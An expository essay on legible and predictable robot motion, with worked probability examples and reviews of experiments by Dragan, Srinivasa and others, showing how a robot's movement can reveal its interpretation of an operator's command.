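# Legible and predictable robot motion as confirmation of intent

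## Two ways for a robot to show what it understood

A person can direct a robot by steering it, or by naming a result and leaving the robot to work out how to reach it. Naming a result is less work for the person, but the robot then has to interpret the instruction, and it can misinterpret it without anyone noticing at first.

Suppose an operator tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to inspect "the building by the bridge". Two buildings fit the description, a pump house to the left of the road and a warehouse to the right. The operator means the warehouse and has forgotten that the pump house exists. The vehicle's software finds both on its map and picks the pump house because it is a few metres closer. The vehicle is about to inspect the wrong building, even though the speech recogniser got every word right and the map is accurate.

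The vehicle could show its plan and wait for approval, or it could set off at once and move so that the operator can see early on which building it is heading for. Roboticists call motion legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Observers include the operator, who gave the command and can stop or correct the robot, and anyone else who watches the motion and infers something from it.

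### Commands that name a goal

"Inspect the building by the bridge" is a goal-level command. It states what the operator wants done but not the route, speed or angle of approach. Armies have long given orders this way. *ADP 6-0*, a 2019 U.S. Army manual on command, defines a mission order as a directive that stresses the results and leaves the method to the subordinate. The reasoning is that when a plan stops fitting the situation, a subordinate who knows the purpose can carry on without new orders. The manual offers no formula for how much detail an order should contain. Too much stifles initiative, too little gives no direction, and the right amount depends on the circumstances.

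The freedom that makes these commands useful also makes them easy to misread. People leave things out of an instruction because they assume the listener already knows them. The operator did not say which building because the operator had only one in mind. "Inspect" is also ambiguous, since the vehicle might circle the outside or go in through the door. The robot's interpretation is what it takes the command to mean, including the goal and any constraints on how to reach it. Soldiers fill in what a command leaves out by drawing on common training and long acquaintance, which the Army deliberately cultivates. Better language software would help a robot do the same, but only up to a point, because "the building by the bridge" fits both buildings.

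The operator would have had to remember the pump house to know that the command needed more detail, and an operator who remembered it would probably have phrased the command differently. So the check has to come from the robot.

Linguists call this kind of check between people grounding. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Conversation and its Structure*, describe it as the work people do in conversation to establish that the hearer has understood the speaker. Grounding does not require words. An elevator button lights up when someone presses it, and the light shows that the call has gone through. This is enough for an elevator because pressing the button can mean only one thing. If a vehicle flashed a light on receiving its command, the operator would know that the message had arrived but not which building the vehicle had chosen.

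Repeating the command is no better. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scale, which the psychologists Clark and Schaefer proposed in 1989, of the ways a hearer can show understanding. It runs from continued attention, the weakest, to verbatim repetition, the strongest, with paraphrase one step below repetition. For the two buildings, that order seems backwards. If the vehicle repeats "the building by the bridge", the operator hears the expected phrase and is reassured, even though the vehicle still has the wrong building. "The pump house" would expose the mistake at once. A useful confirmation has to describe the robot's choice in a way that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

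The confirmation also has to come early. Before the vehicle moves, the operator can correct a misunderstanding with one word. Once the vehicle has reached the pump house, it has to drive back. In the worst case, the operator doesn't notice the mistake even after the report arrives, and files the pump house's good condition under "warehouse".

### The explicit preview

An explicit preview is a plan the robot shows or tells the operator before it acts. The vehicle might highlight the pump house on the operator's map, draw its intended route, and wait.

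The nearest human counterpart is the military backbrief. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual for commanders and their staffs, defines it as a briefing in which subordinates review for the commander how they intend to accomplish their mission. (The Army issued a new edition in May 2022, according to Soldier Systems.) In the manual, subordinates give a confirmation brief immediately after receiving an order and a backbrief later, once they have had time to complete a plan. This distinction may nearly vanish for a robot, which can often compute a route moments after settling on an interpretation.

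Such a briefing gives the commander something close to what the vehicle's operator needs. In training material from Marine Corps University, a commander explains that the confirmation brief reveals gaps in the plan and discrepancies between the commander's plan and those of subordinates. A commander is unlikely to find these faults by rereading the original order, which will look fine to the person who wrote it.

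In a well-known example from the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman in April 1864 with a goal-level command: move against Johnston's army, break it up, and push as far as possible into the enemy's interior. Grant said he would not lay down a plan of campaign, but he added a request, which the U.S. Army reprints: "Submit to me, however, as early as you can, your plan of operation." Sherman replied within the week. He restated the goal in his own words and spelled out a constraint that Grant had at most implied, that he must keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. If Sherman had misjudged what Grant wanted, Grant could have seen it in the letter before anyone marched.

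The difficulty with previews is that they take time. The U.S. Army notes that backbriefs need fewer resources than any other kind of rehearsal and are often the only option when time is short. But when a situation calls for a very quick reaction, commanders give orders by word of mouth, and leaders then verify that subordinates have understood the critical tasks only "if time permits". The same manual warns that people may overlook or misunderstand important information in a verbal order. So leaders are most likely to skip the check in the conditions that make a misunderstanding more likely. It is hard to see how a rule could prevent this when there is no time for the check.

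The comparison has limits. Officers brief one another on operations that may last for days, whereas a robot can draw its route on a screen almost instantly. The robot's preview mainly takes up the operator's attention, along with time the robot could have spent working instead of waiting for an answer.

### Implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone booking systems faced a version of this problem decades ago. Their systems often misheard callers and needed to check, but callers disliked the checking. One solution was to build the check into the next question. When the system hears a request for a flight to Boston, it replies, "What time do you want to fly to Boston?" If Boston is right, the caller names a time, and the check has added no extra step. If the caller said Austin, they can hear the error in the question.

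Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, call this implicit confirmation. In explicit confirmation, the system states what it has understood and asks whether that is correct. This makes errors easy to fix, because the caller only has to say "no", but it is slow and awkward. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling in a speech dialog system*, found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end, with fewer interruptions, when the dialogue went without error, but preferred explicit confirmation when an error occurred. A designer has to choose between the two before knowing whether there will be an error.

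Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, measured how people respond when an implicit check contains a mistake. Twenty people telephoned two Dutch train-timetable systems, one that mostly confirmed implicitly and one that always asked outright. The researchers analysed 443 exchanges in which a system checked something and the caller responded. When the system had understood correctly, 54% of replies to an implicit check supplied new information, against 11% after an explicit question, so the conversation moved faster. When it had misunderstood, callers used an average of 7.1 words to answer an implicit check and 3.4 to answer an explicit one. After an implicit check, they had to decline the question and go back to the assumption behind it. Silence was also more common after a faulty implicit check (10% against 3%).

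Only 29 of the 443 exchanges analyzed involved an implicit check with a mistake in it, and the two systems also differed in voice and prompt length. A more serious limitation for anyone hoping to use the method in robots is that the researchers excluded 44 other exchanges before the analysis, including those in which a caller let a wrong result stand, by accident or on purpose. Implicit confirmation treats silence as agreement, so it matters most how often people stay silent when they should object, and this can't be worked out from the remaining exchanges.

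Krahmer and colleagues suggested a compromise in which a system confirms implicitly until the caller's replies show signs of trouble, then switches to explicit questions. Jurafsky and Martin set out another scheme, based on the system's confidence. The system rejects what it heard if its confidence is very low, asks for explicit confirmation if it is somewhat higher, confirms implicitly if it is high, and skips confirmation if it is very high.

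This scheme handles the two buildings poorly because it scores confidence in the words, and the vehicle's speech recogniser had every word right. If it scored confidence in the interpretation instead, two buildings that fit about equally well would produce a low score, and the vehicle should stop and ask. But that works only if the software identifies both buildings. If the warehouse were missing from its map, the pump house would get a very high score, and the vehicle would skip confirmation when only the operator could catch the error.

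A robot gives implicit confirmation by acting on its interpretation in a way that reveals it, so that the operator can object without being asked. The U.S. Army similarly expects subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses permission. Soldiers make this report in words, but the proposal for robots is that the movement itself could serve as the report. This carries a risk that the telephone systems did not, because a vehicle that wrongly sets off towards the pump house has already begun to carry out its mistake, whereas a booking system that wrongly guesses Boston can be corrected before anyone boards a plane.

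### Why people see goals in movement

All of this depends on people readily seeing purposes in movement, and there is good evidence that they do. Psychologists call this teleological reasoning, which means explaining behaviour by the end it serves. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, base their account of robot motion on the work of the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, who described how people reason both from action to goal and from goal to action. Someone who sees a person pouring coffee beans into a grinder infers that the person will end up with a cup of coffee. If the observer already knows that the person wants coffee, they expect the beans to go into the grinder. Even infants show surprise when an action and its goal do not fit together.

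In Csibra and Gergely's account, people connect actions to goals through the principle of rational action, which is the expectation that an agent will pursue its goal by efficient or at least justifiable means. People can therefore predict roughly what an agent will do if they know its goal, and they can infer the goal of an action in progress by asking which end state it would bring about most efficiently. Dragan and Srinivasa add that the principle has also held up for non-human agents, including robots.

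If the vehicle now leaves the road and bears left, it is taking an efficient route to the pump house but a poor one to the warehouse. An operator who has both buildings in mind can immediately infer that it is going to the pump house. In this case, though, the operator has forgotten the pump house, so it is not among the candidate goals, meaning the goals that the observer thinks the robot might be pursuing. This operator may have no idea where the vehicle is going, but can see that it is not taking a sensible route to the warehouse, and may stop it for that reason alone. Or the operator may assume that the vehicle is avoiding some mud and let it continue.

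Much depends on what the observer considers efficient. For a hand reaching across a table, the shortest path is a reasonable first guess. But a vehicle may have a reason for a detour that a distant observer cannot see, and people may expect different things of the same machine. Dragan and Srinivasa name this as a key challenge, because the robot has to learn what each observer expects it to minimise.

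Most robot motion is planned without considering how people will interpret it. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan calls ordinary robot motion purely functional, in that it has to reach the goal and avoid collisions. She adds that motion is sometimes the only way a robot can communicate, as with an industrial arm that has no screen or voice. People who watch such a machine will infer intentions from its movements whether or not an engineer planned for it, and some of their guesses will be wrong.

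An operator in a hurry might therefore discover that the robot has misunderstood either from a preview, which takes time, or from its first movements, which requires letting it start. The question is whether legible motion can replace the preview when time is short or only supplement it. The answer may differ between an operator with a single vehicle in view and one responsible for thirty, and it may change again if an adversary is also watching.

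## Legible motion and predictable motion defined

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion, which matches what people expect, from legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal. They rejected roboticists' earlier assumption that a robot's purpose would be clear if it moved the way people expected. They argued that a robot often has to give up some predictability to be more legible, and vice versa.

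An operator checking what a robot understood does not yet know which goal it has chosen, so legibility matters most to them. A robot that moves as efficiently as everyone expects may leave the operator unsure of its goal for half the journey.

### Inferences in opposite directions

Legibility depends on inferring a goal from an action, and predictability on inferring an action from a goal, two inferences that Csibra and Gergely described. In the 2014 journal version of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa write these inferences as two functions. The first takes the part of the path seen so far and returns a goal. The sooner it returns the right goal, the more legible the path. The second takes a goal and returns a complete path. The closer the robot's actual path is to this one, the more predictable the robot is.

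They compare the two kinds of motion to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but in a diary they fall back on habit. A friend who opened the diary would expect the usual scrawl, so careful writing would be easier to read but more surprising.

Something similar happens when a robot hand reaches for the right-hand one of two objects standing side by side on a table. Anyone who knew the goal would expect the hand to reach straight for it, but the first part of that motion would also be a sensible way to reach for the object on the left. If the hand swings out to the right before closing in, the goal is clear early, though nobody who knew the goal would have expected the longer path.

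### From expected cost to a probability for each goal

To plan legible motion, a robot needs an observer model, which predicts how someone watching will infer its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa build theirs from a cost function, C, which assigns every path a number, with lower numbers for paths that look more efficient to the observer. C describes what the observer thinks the robot is trying to minimise, which may differ from what the robot actually minimises. It could be path length, or it could include smoothness, distance from obstacles, or where the robot is looking. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C.

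People are not astonished when a robot strays a little from the best path, so the model gives the other paths some probability too. That probability falls exponentially as the cost rises:

P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

Each extra unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. Dragan and Srinivasa also use exp(−C) as a predictability score between 0 and 1.

The observer of a legible motion has to reason the other way, from path to goal, and Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

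P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, or how likely the observer thought each goal was before the robot moved. The middle term is harder to calculate. It is the share of all possible paths to that goal, weighted by their probability, that begin with the motion the observer has just seen. There are infinitely many such paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa use an approximation in which the cheapest path stands in for all the rest. The result is:

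P(goal | motion so far) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + cheapest cost from here to the goal)) ÷ exp(−(cheapest cost from the start to the goal)) × P(goal)

This measures how inefficient the robot's motion has been if it is heading to that goal. A goal keeps its full weight if the motion so far lies on the most efficient route to it, and loses most of that weight if the robot would have to double back to reach it. The final step scales the weights so that the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to one.

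These probabilities change as the robot moves, and a legible path is one on which the true goal's probability rises early. The legibility score is therefore an average over the whole movement, in which earlier moments count for more:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weighting f(t) can be as simple as T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so that the weight is greatest at the start and falls to zero by the end. Without this weighting, a path with a confusing start could still score well by being obvious at the end, when the robot has nearly arrived and the observer no longer needs the information.

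*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) still uses this time-weighted average for legibility. It measures predictability slightly differently, as the average log-probability that someone who knows the goal would assign to each step of the completed path.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) and has two candidate goals, one at (3,4) and one at (−3,4). Each is 5 units away. The cost is path length, the observer thinks both goals are equally likely, and the robot is going to the one on the right. (Dragan and Srinivasa use squared velocity in their own examples, but length is easier to work out by hand.)

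If the robot moves one unit straight towards the right goal, it has 4 units left to go. The trip still totals 5 units, the minimum, so the right goal keeps a weight of exp(0), or 1. The left goal is now 4.82 units away. A trip there would total 5.82 units, 0.82 more than necessary, so its weight is exp(−0.82), or 0.44. The probability of the right goal is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.44), or 0.69.

If the robot instead moves one unit sideways to (1,0), it is 4.47 units from the right goal and 5.66 units from the left. The right goal's weight falls to exp(−0.47), or 0.62, and the left goal's falls to exp(−1.66), or 0.19, so the probability of the right goal is now 0.77. If the robot then heads straight for the right goal, its whole path is about 9% longer than the direct one.

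The sideways step makes the robot's path look less efficient for either goal, but more so for the left goal, so the right goal becomes more likely. This is exaggeration, a deliberate departure from the most efficient path that helps distinguish the true goal from the others. At constant speed, with the weighting T − t, the detour raises the legibility score for the whole path modestly, from 0.77 to 0.81. The right goal already has a probability of 0.92 halfway along the direct path, which leaves little room for improvement.

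Equal priors suit a stranger watching the robot better than an operator, who has just given a command and usually expects the robot to have understood it. Suppose the operator meant the left goal and thinks there is a 0.10 probability that the robot is heading for the right goal. Moving one unit straight towards the right goal raises that probability to 0.20, and moving one unit sideways raises it to 0.27. In both cases the operator still thinks the robot has probably understood, and would need to see much more before objecting.

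The figures also depend on how much a unit of cost matters to the observer. If every distance in the example doubles, including the first move, the probability after moving straight rises from 0.69 to 0.84, although the scene's proportions stay the same. Dragan and Srinivasa note a practical consequence, that reaching for something close puts more of a burden on the robot's motion. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a common version of the model that multiplies the cost by a constant, β. When β is zero, the observer expects the robot to move at random, and when β is very high, the observer expects only the best path. Unless someone has measured β for a particular observer, numbers like 0.69 and 0.77 are good for comparing two paths but not for forecasting what that person will believe.

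### When the two properties coincide and when they conflict

If the candidate goals lie in opposite directions, predictable motion is already legible. Suppose one goal is 5 units to the right and the other is 5 units to the left. After the robot moves one unit straight towards the right goal, the observer assigns that goal a probability of 0.88, and no other first step of that length gives a higher probability. If the pump house and the warehouse were at opposite ends of a road, the vehicle could show its destination by driving straight towards it.

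The conflict appears when the goals are close together. If they are moved to (0.5,5) and (−0.5,5), travelling one unit straight towards the right goal gives it a probability of 0.51, hardly better than chance. Travelling one unit sideways gives 0.55 but makes the full path about 20% longer than the direct one. Compared with the earlier example, the robot travels about twice as much extra distance for a little over half the gain. Exaggeration is therefore less efficient in the scenes where an observer most needs it.

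Dragan and Srinivasa describe another case in which legibility and predictability coincide, where three goals are in a row and a robot is heading for the middle one. If the robot leans to either side, it appears to be going to a neighbouring goal, so the most legible path is the direct one. Even that path isn't very legible, so the robot would have to show its goal by some means other than the shape of its path.

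Legibility comes in degrees, so a designer can also choose how legible a motion should be. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained a system to generate paths at a requested level of legibility, from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible), with predictable motion at 0. That placement is reasonable for their task, in which a robot arm reaches for one of two blocks, but it would not suit every task. When the goals lie in opposite directions, the predictable path belongs at the top of the scale. They tested the system only in simulation and without human observers, so their results show that the paths score as intended, but not whether people would read them that way.

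### The experiment with 432 recruits

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their theory on 432 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a simulated dot, a human, or HERB, a mobile robot with two arms. Each character had one path with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score. HERB's more predictable path scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while its more legible path scored 0.42 for predictability and 0.67 for legibility.

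The researchers tried to make the path the only difference between the videos. HERB's elbow, fingers and timing were the same in both. They cropped out the human's head, because people can tell a great deal from where someone is looking. They also slowed the videos down.

To measure legibility, the researchers asked each participant to stop the video as soon as they knew which object the character was going for, and recorded the time and the answer. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Each participant saw only one video because the goal was the same in all of them.

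A different set of participants judged predictability. They learned the goal in advance, imagined the path the character would take, and drew it. Then they watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their path. Each participant saw both paths for one character.

The legible paths had an average legibility score of 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = .019), but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. Participants who guessed at random moments would have averaged 2.5.

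The advantage was clear for the dot and HERB, and weaker for the human. People who watched the human make the exaggerated reach usually answered correctly but took longer to do so. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm ideas about how humans move that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

The predictable paths also matched expectations better overall, by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, again a small effect. This result held for the dot but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa report that it also held for the human, but they print an adjusted p-value of 0.28, which would not support the claim and may be a misprint for 0.028.

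These results support the idea that a robot can reveal its goal sooner by taking a path people would not have expected. They don't show how many seconds such a path would save an operator, because the videos ran slowly and the viewers had no job to do and nothing to lose by waiting. The experiment also tested only one reach to one place.

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) make this last criticism of the field in general in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. Researchers typically generate the best path according to their own method, compare it with one alternative, and conclude that their method is better, when it might do worse elsewhere in the same workspace. Wallkotter and colleagues instead prepared a fixed set of robot movements, stopped each one partway, and asked people to guess the goal. They checked how closely people's success rate followed each of ten scoring formulas,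 including the one Dragan and Srinivasa use. They found that the angle from which people watched a movement affected its legibility, which a formula based only on positions in space does not account for.

According to *Through the Clutter* (2024), a method by Bodden and others performed best in that comparison. Bodden's formula, as Wallkotter and colleagues write it, has no term for the other goals. It penalises motion that seems aimed somewhere other than the true goal, judging for example by the direction of the hand's movement. A robot can do well by aiming at the right object early, without steering away from the wrong one. So Dragan and Srinivasa's formula seems to make the contrast between legible and predictable motion sharper than it has to be.

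It is also unclear whether ordinary people separate the two ideas. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, point out that someone who understands what a robot is doing may feel that it is predictable. Yet when they developed a questionnaire with 1,223 participants, the answers fell into three groups, which they named illegibility, explainability and predictability. This suggests that people distinguish the two ideas to some extent, although part of the separation may arise because negatively worded questions often cluster together whatever they are about. Participants in the main development study also judged still pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station, so they never saw it move.

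### What people expected of HERB

HERB's legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as the path meant to be predictable. The drawings help explain this, since participants mostly drew a straight line to the object for the dot and the human, but for HERB some drew a straight line and others drew something closer to the exaggerated path.

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people with no technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected the same approach, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB was too stiff to reach smoothly and would move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above.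 The fifth imagined it pushing against the other object, using it as a prop.

These are all reasonable things to expect of an unfamiliar machine. But the calculation starts from the cost function C, and here every observer had a different C. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the person watching it. They attribute the small effects in the larger experiment mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer.

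The legibility result held for HERB, which is a little surprising because the legibility score uses the same cost function. This is probably because people with quite different ideas about how HERB moves can still agree that a hand swinging away from an object is probably not reaching for it. If so, legible motion may tolerate a poor observer model better than predictable motion does, but three characters and a single reach are too little evidence to be sure.

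One way around the problem is to collect examples of motion instead of assuming a cost function. Pagliarani and colleagues propose asking people to demonstrate the motion they would choose for a given goal, then fitting a probability distribution to the demonstrations. They would then lower the probability of paths that tend to make people step in and correct a working robot. The proposal is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the telephone systems that took silence for agreement, because someone who lets a robot carry on may approve of its path or may not have been looking.

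### Explicability

A robot can also confuse someone who knows its goal. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs might be its easiest option. A person who doesn't know about this difficulty will be baffled, and probably annoyed, even though they set the goal themselves.

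Zhang and colleagues call a plan explicable if people can make sense of it. They attribute inexplicable plans to differences between the robot's model of its own abilities and the person's idea of them. Their robot chooses the plan with the lowest total of cost plus a penalty for departing from what the person would expect. Since the robot can't observe that expectation directly, they had people label each action in sample plans with the task it seemed to serve, and trained a statistical model on the labels. In one version, a plan's explicability is the share of its actions that the model can label with a task. A rover's plan scores lower if the rover drives to a square and straight back for no apparent reason.

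Legibility is easy to distinguish from explicability because it concerns which goal the robot has, whereas explicability usually takes the goal as known. Predictability is harder to distinguish from explicability. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define explicability as closeness to what the observer expects given a known goal, which is nearly how Dragan and Srinivasa define predictability. Chakraborti and colleagues reserve "predictability" for whether the observer can tell how the rest of a plan will unfold.

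A path can be reasonable without being foreseeable, which is why the two ideas have separate names. Suppose the vehicle can reach the warehouse by either of two equally short roads around a pond. The operator would find either road reasonable but could not say in advance which one the vehicle will take. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) scores explicability by the distance between a robot's plan and the nearest of the plans a person expects, so both roads get full marks. Dragan and Srinivasa's predictability score would also rate the roads equally, because it depends only on cost. It measures how reasonable a path looks, which is the same as how foreseeable it is only when there is one best path.

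A legible path may not be explicable, because the legibility formula compares the candidate goals only with one another. A very strange path can still score well if it is even stranger for the wrong goal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues address this by adding another possible explanation, that the robot has broken down or is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. Every path has the same small probability under this explanation.

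Adding "something else" as an option can change the probabilities a lot. If the robot with goals at (3,4) and (−3,4) moves three units sideways, to a point directly below the right-hand goal, the original formula gives that goal a probability of 0.96, about the same as if the robot had moved three units straight towards it. With "something else" added at an illustrative weight of 0.1, the right-hand goal still has a probability of 0.87 after three units straight towards it, but only 0.56 after three units sideways. This is because the detour cuts that goal's own weight to 0.14, not much more than the 0.1 for "something else". Dragan and Srinivasa guard against the same problem with a trust region, which limits how inefficient a legible path may be.

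Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues tested the idea with drawings of an office robot on a grid. They told participants that the robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing some other job, and they included a plant and a bin in the picture without mentioning them. In one version, the robot took a roundabout path that left it unable to reach the mail. Under the usual assumption that coffee and mail were the only possible goals, it had to be fetching coffee, but 27 of 30 participants answered that it was fetching neither. In the other version, the robot took a path that people would expect, and 28 of 31 participants correctly answered coffee.

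A path can also look stranger when better ones are available. In another of their tests, 22 people rated how surprising a plan was, from 0 to 10, on two nearly identical maps. They gave it 8.2 on the map with more ways to reach the goal and 7.6 on the other. A sensible detour could therefore surprise an operator who has an incomplete map and thinks a shorter road is open.

An operator who concludes "neither" may at least stop the robot, which is useful if it has misunderstood the command. But if the robot understood correctly and was exaggerating its motion to show it, the operator has interrupted a correct job because of a movement meant to reassure them.

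## Generating legible motion and limiting exaggeration

The legibility score can compare two paths, but a robot also needs a way to find a good one. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) used gradient ascent, a standard method that improves a path in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest.

### From the efficient path to the legible one

The planner, which is the software that chooses the path, stores it as a list of points. It begins with the most efficient path to the goal and works out how a small shift of each point would change the legibility score. It then moves all the points a little in the directions that help most, and repeats the process on the new path, sometimes for thousands of rounds. Every round follows the same rule:

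new path = old path + (1/η) M⁻¹ ∇Legibility

The gradient, ∇Legibility, gives the best direction to move each point and how strongly the score responds. A larger η makes the steps smaller. M⁻¹ spreads each point's shift to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly.

If there are two candidate goals and the observer expects the robot to minimise squared velocity, the best direction to shift the path is the same at every point. It is parallel to the line from the wrong goal to the correct one. For a robot at (0,0) with its correct goal at (3,4) and the wrong one at (−3,4), that direction is directly to the right. The two ends of the path stay fixed, so the middle bows outwards, away from the left-hand goal.

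Dragan and Srinivasa's planner produces exaggerated motion because it optimizes only the score, and bowing outwards raises the score. They did not program in exaggeration, which is one of the twelve principles of Disney animation. A designer can make the bulge come earlier or later by changing the weighting f(t).

Gradient ascent stops at any path that beats its close neighbours, even when a very different path would be better. Dragan and Srinivasa note that this can happen even in simple scenes. The planner also needs the lowest cost from each point on the path to each goal. With a simple cost function, a short formula gives this value, and they could plan for an arm with seven joints in real time. With obstacles and many joints, usually no such formula exists, so the planner has to approximate.

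### Why the score needs a limit

Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in a scene like this one, bending the path further sideways always raises its score, so there is no limit to how inefficient the path can become.

The earlier example, with path length as the cost, shows why. The right-hand goal has a probability of 0.96 after the robot moves 3 units sideways, 0.996 after 10 units and 0.998 after 100, although the goal was only 5 units away at the start. The length of the detour does not lower this probability, because it counts equally against both goals and cancels out when the formula scales the probabilities to add up to one.

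A real observer would have settled on "something else" long before then. The trust region adds one condition to the search:

C(path) ≤ β

Here β is the highest cost the planner may accept. While the path's cost is below β, the planner improves it as before. Once the path reaches the limit, the planner drops the part of each step that would raise the cost and keeps the rest, so the path can still change shape but cannot become less efficient. The limit stops the robot from taking very odd paths, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it does not fix the observer model, which is still wrong about them.

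### The test of seven limits

To find out where the model fails, Dragan and Srinivasa made seven paths for a simulated dot moving towards one of two goals. One was the efficient path, and the planner produced the other six with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people, each of whom watched one 28-second video. As in their earlier experiment, they measured legibility by letting viewers stop the video and name the goal. They removed incomplete responses and people who failed an attention question, which left 297 responses.

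The choice of limit accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, ten times the share that the choice of path accounted for in the experiment with the dot, the human and HERB. Average legibility peaked at a limit of β = 40, and every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the efficient path. Exaggeration can clearly make motion more legible, at least for a dot with nothing else around it.

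Legibility levelled off at the highest limits, although the researchers had expected it to fall again. The score at 320 was not significantly lower than at 40, and they do not report a significant difference between 40 and either 20 or 80. So 40 looks more like a point on a plateau than a sharp peak.

At 320, though, the average was misleading, because almost everyone stopped the video either near the start or near the end. Some viewers recognized the goal from the dot's first swerve, while the rest apparently had to wait until the dot reached it.

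Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people, who saw the first half of the efficient path, the path at 40 or the path at 320. The participants named the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and rated how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither goal. They were more confident and more often right with the path at 40 than with the efficient path or the path at 320. Their belief that the dot was heading for neither goal was much stronger at 320 than at 40 (p < .001).

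The result for confidence is less certain. The paper gives p = 0.45 for the difference between 40 and 320, which would mean there was no reliable difference, but the test statistic printed next to it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The 0.45 is probably a misprint.

Without the follow-up, extreme exaggeration would have looked harmless. Researchers often measure legibility by letting viewers stop a video, but this method can miss confusion in the middle of a movement, when an operator has to decide whether to intervene.

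The limit of 40 can't be reused for other robots, because if every distance in the scene doubled and the dot took the same time, the cost of every path would quadruple. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn the limit from its user, or allow more exaggeration in more ambiguous scenes. They also think a human figure would need a tighter limit than a dot, because viewers hesitated when the human in their earlier experiment reached in an unusual way.

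### Clutter and obstacles

On a crowded table, most objects have neighbours on both sides, like the middle goal in a row of three, so exaggerating the robot's motion can help only a little.

In *Through the Clutter*, 40 people watched real Baxter robots, which are two-armed humanoids, reach for objects on two tables. One table held five objects side by side, and the other held 20 in a jumble. The robots paused partway through each reach while participants ranked their guesses about the target. The robots used two motion planners. One was the method by Bodden and others that had done best in Wallkotter and colleagues' comparison. The other was a new planner that treated the robot's hand as if the target attracted it and the other objects repelled it.

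With both planners, people's first guesses were further from the right object on the cluttered table, which held 20 objects, than on the table with five (p < .0001). Some of this is unavoidable, since a blind guess has a one in 20 chance of being right instead of one in five. The planners did about equally well with five objects, but with 20 the new planner led to significantly closer guesses. A method that works with two bottles on an empty table may therefore be a poor choice for a workshop, although results from a single cluttered table cannot show which method would be best there.

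The researchers also asked participants how the robot should move. Most wanted smoother motion than the new planner produced, and many recommended straight lines, which is roughly the path gradient ascent starts from. Some disliked how the older planner made the robot hover above the table before dropping to the object.

People expect a robot to keep clear of obstacles, but Dragan and Srinivasa found that their planner moved the path much closer to an obstacle when that helped to show which goal the robot was heading for. They showed this with computed paths and did not test it on people. If the vehicle from the opening example drove very close to a wall to show that it was not going to the warehouse, the operator might reasonably suspect a steering fault.

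### What the observer can see

All these calculations assume an observer who can see exactly where the robot is. Someone sitting beside a robot arm may hardly notice a sideways sweep, because the hand is moving almost directly towards or away from them.

In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) changed the calculation to account for the observer's viewpoint. Their planner converts the path and the goals into a flat picture, as the observer would see them, then calculates legibility within that picture. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher, so a robot reaching for it exaggerates its motion upwards. The upward path is no less efficient than the sideways one.

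A test with a dot seen from the side produced 196 usable responses. The path planned for that view was significantly more legible than the other (p = .040), but both became less legible towards the end, when the dot started to come down. Several participants wrote that the dot "appeared to be changing goals", because moving down in the picture looks the same as moving towards the nearer bottle.

The researchers then tested a simulated robot arm from two viewpoints, with 278 usable responses. People named the right object 44% of the time when the planner accounted for their viewpoint, and 20% when it did not. That is a large improvement, but if people were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, both rates are below the 50% expected from guessing. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that arm movement may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest that the robot could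 also move its head and torso.

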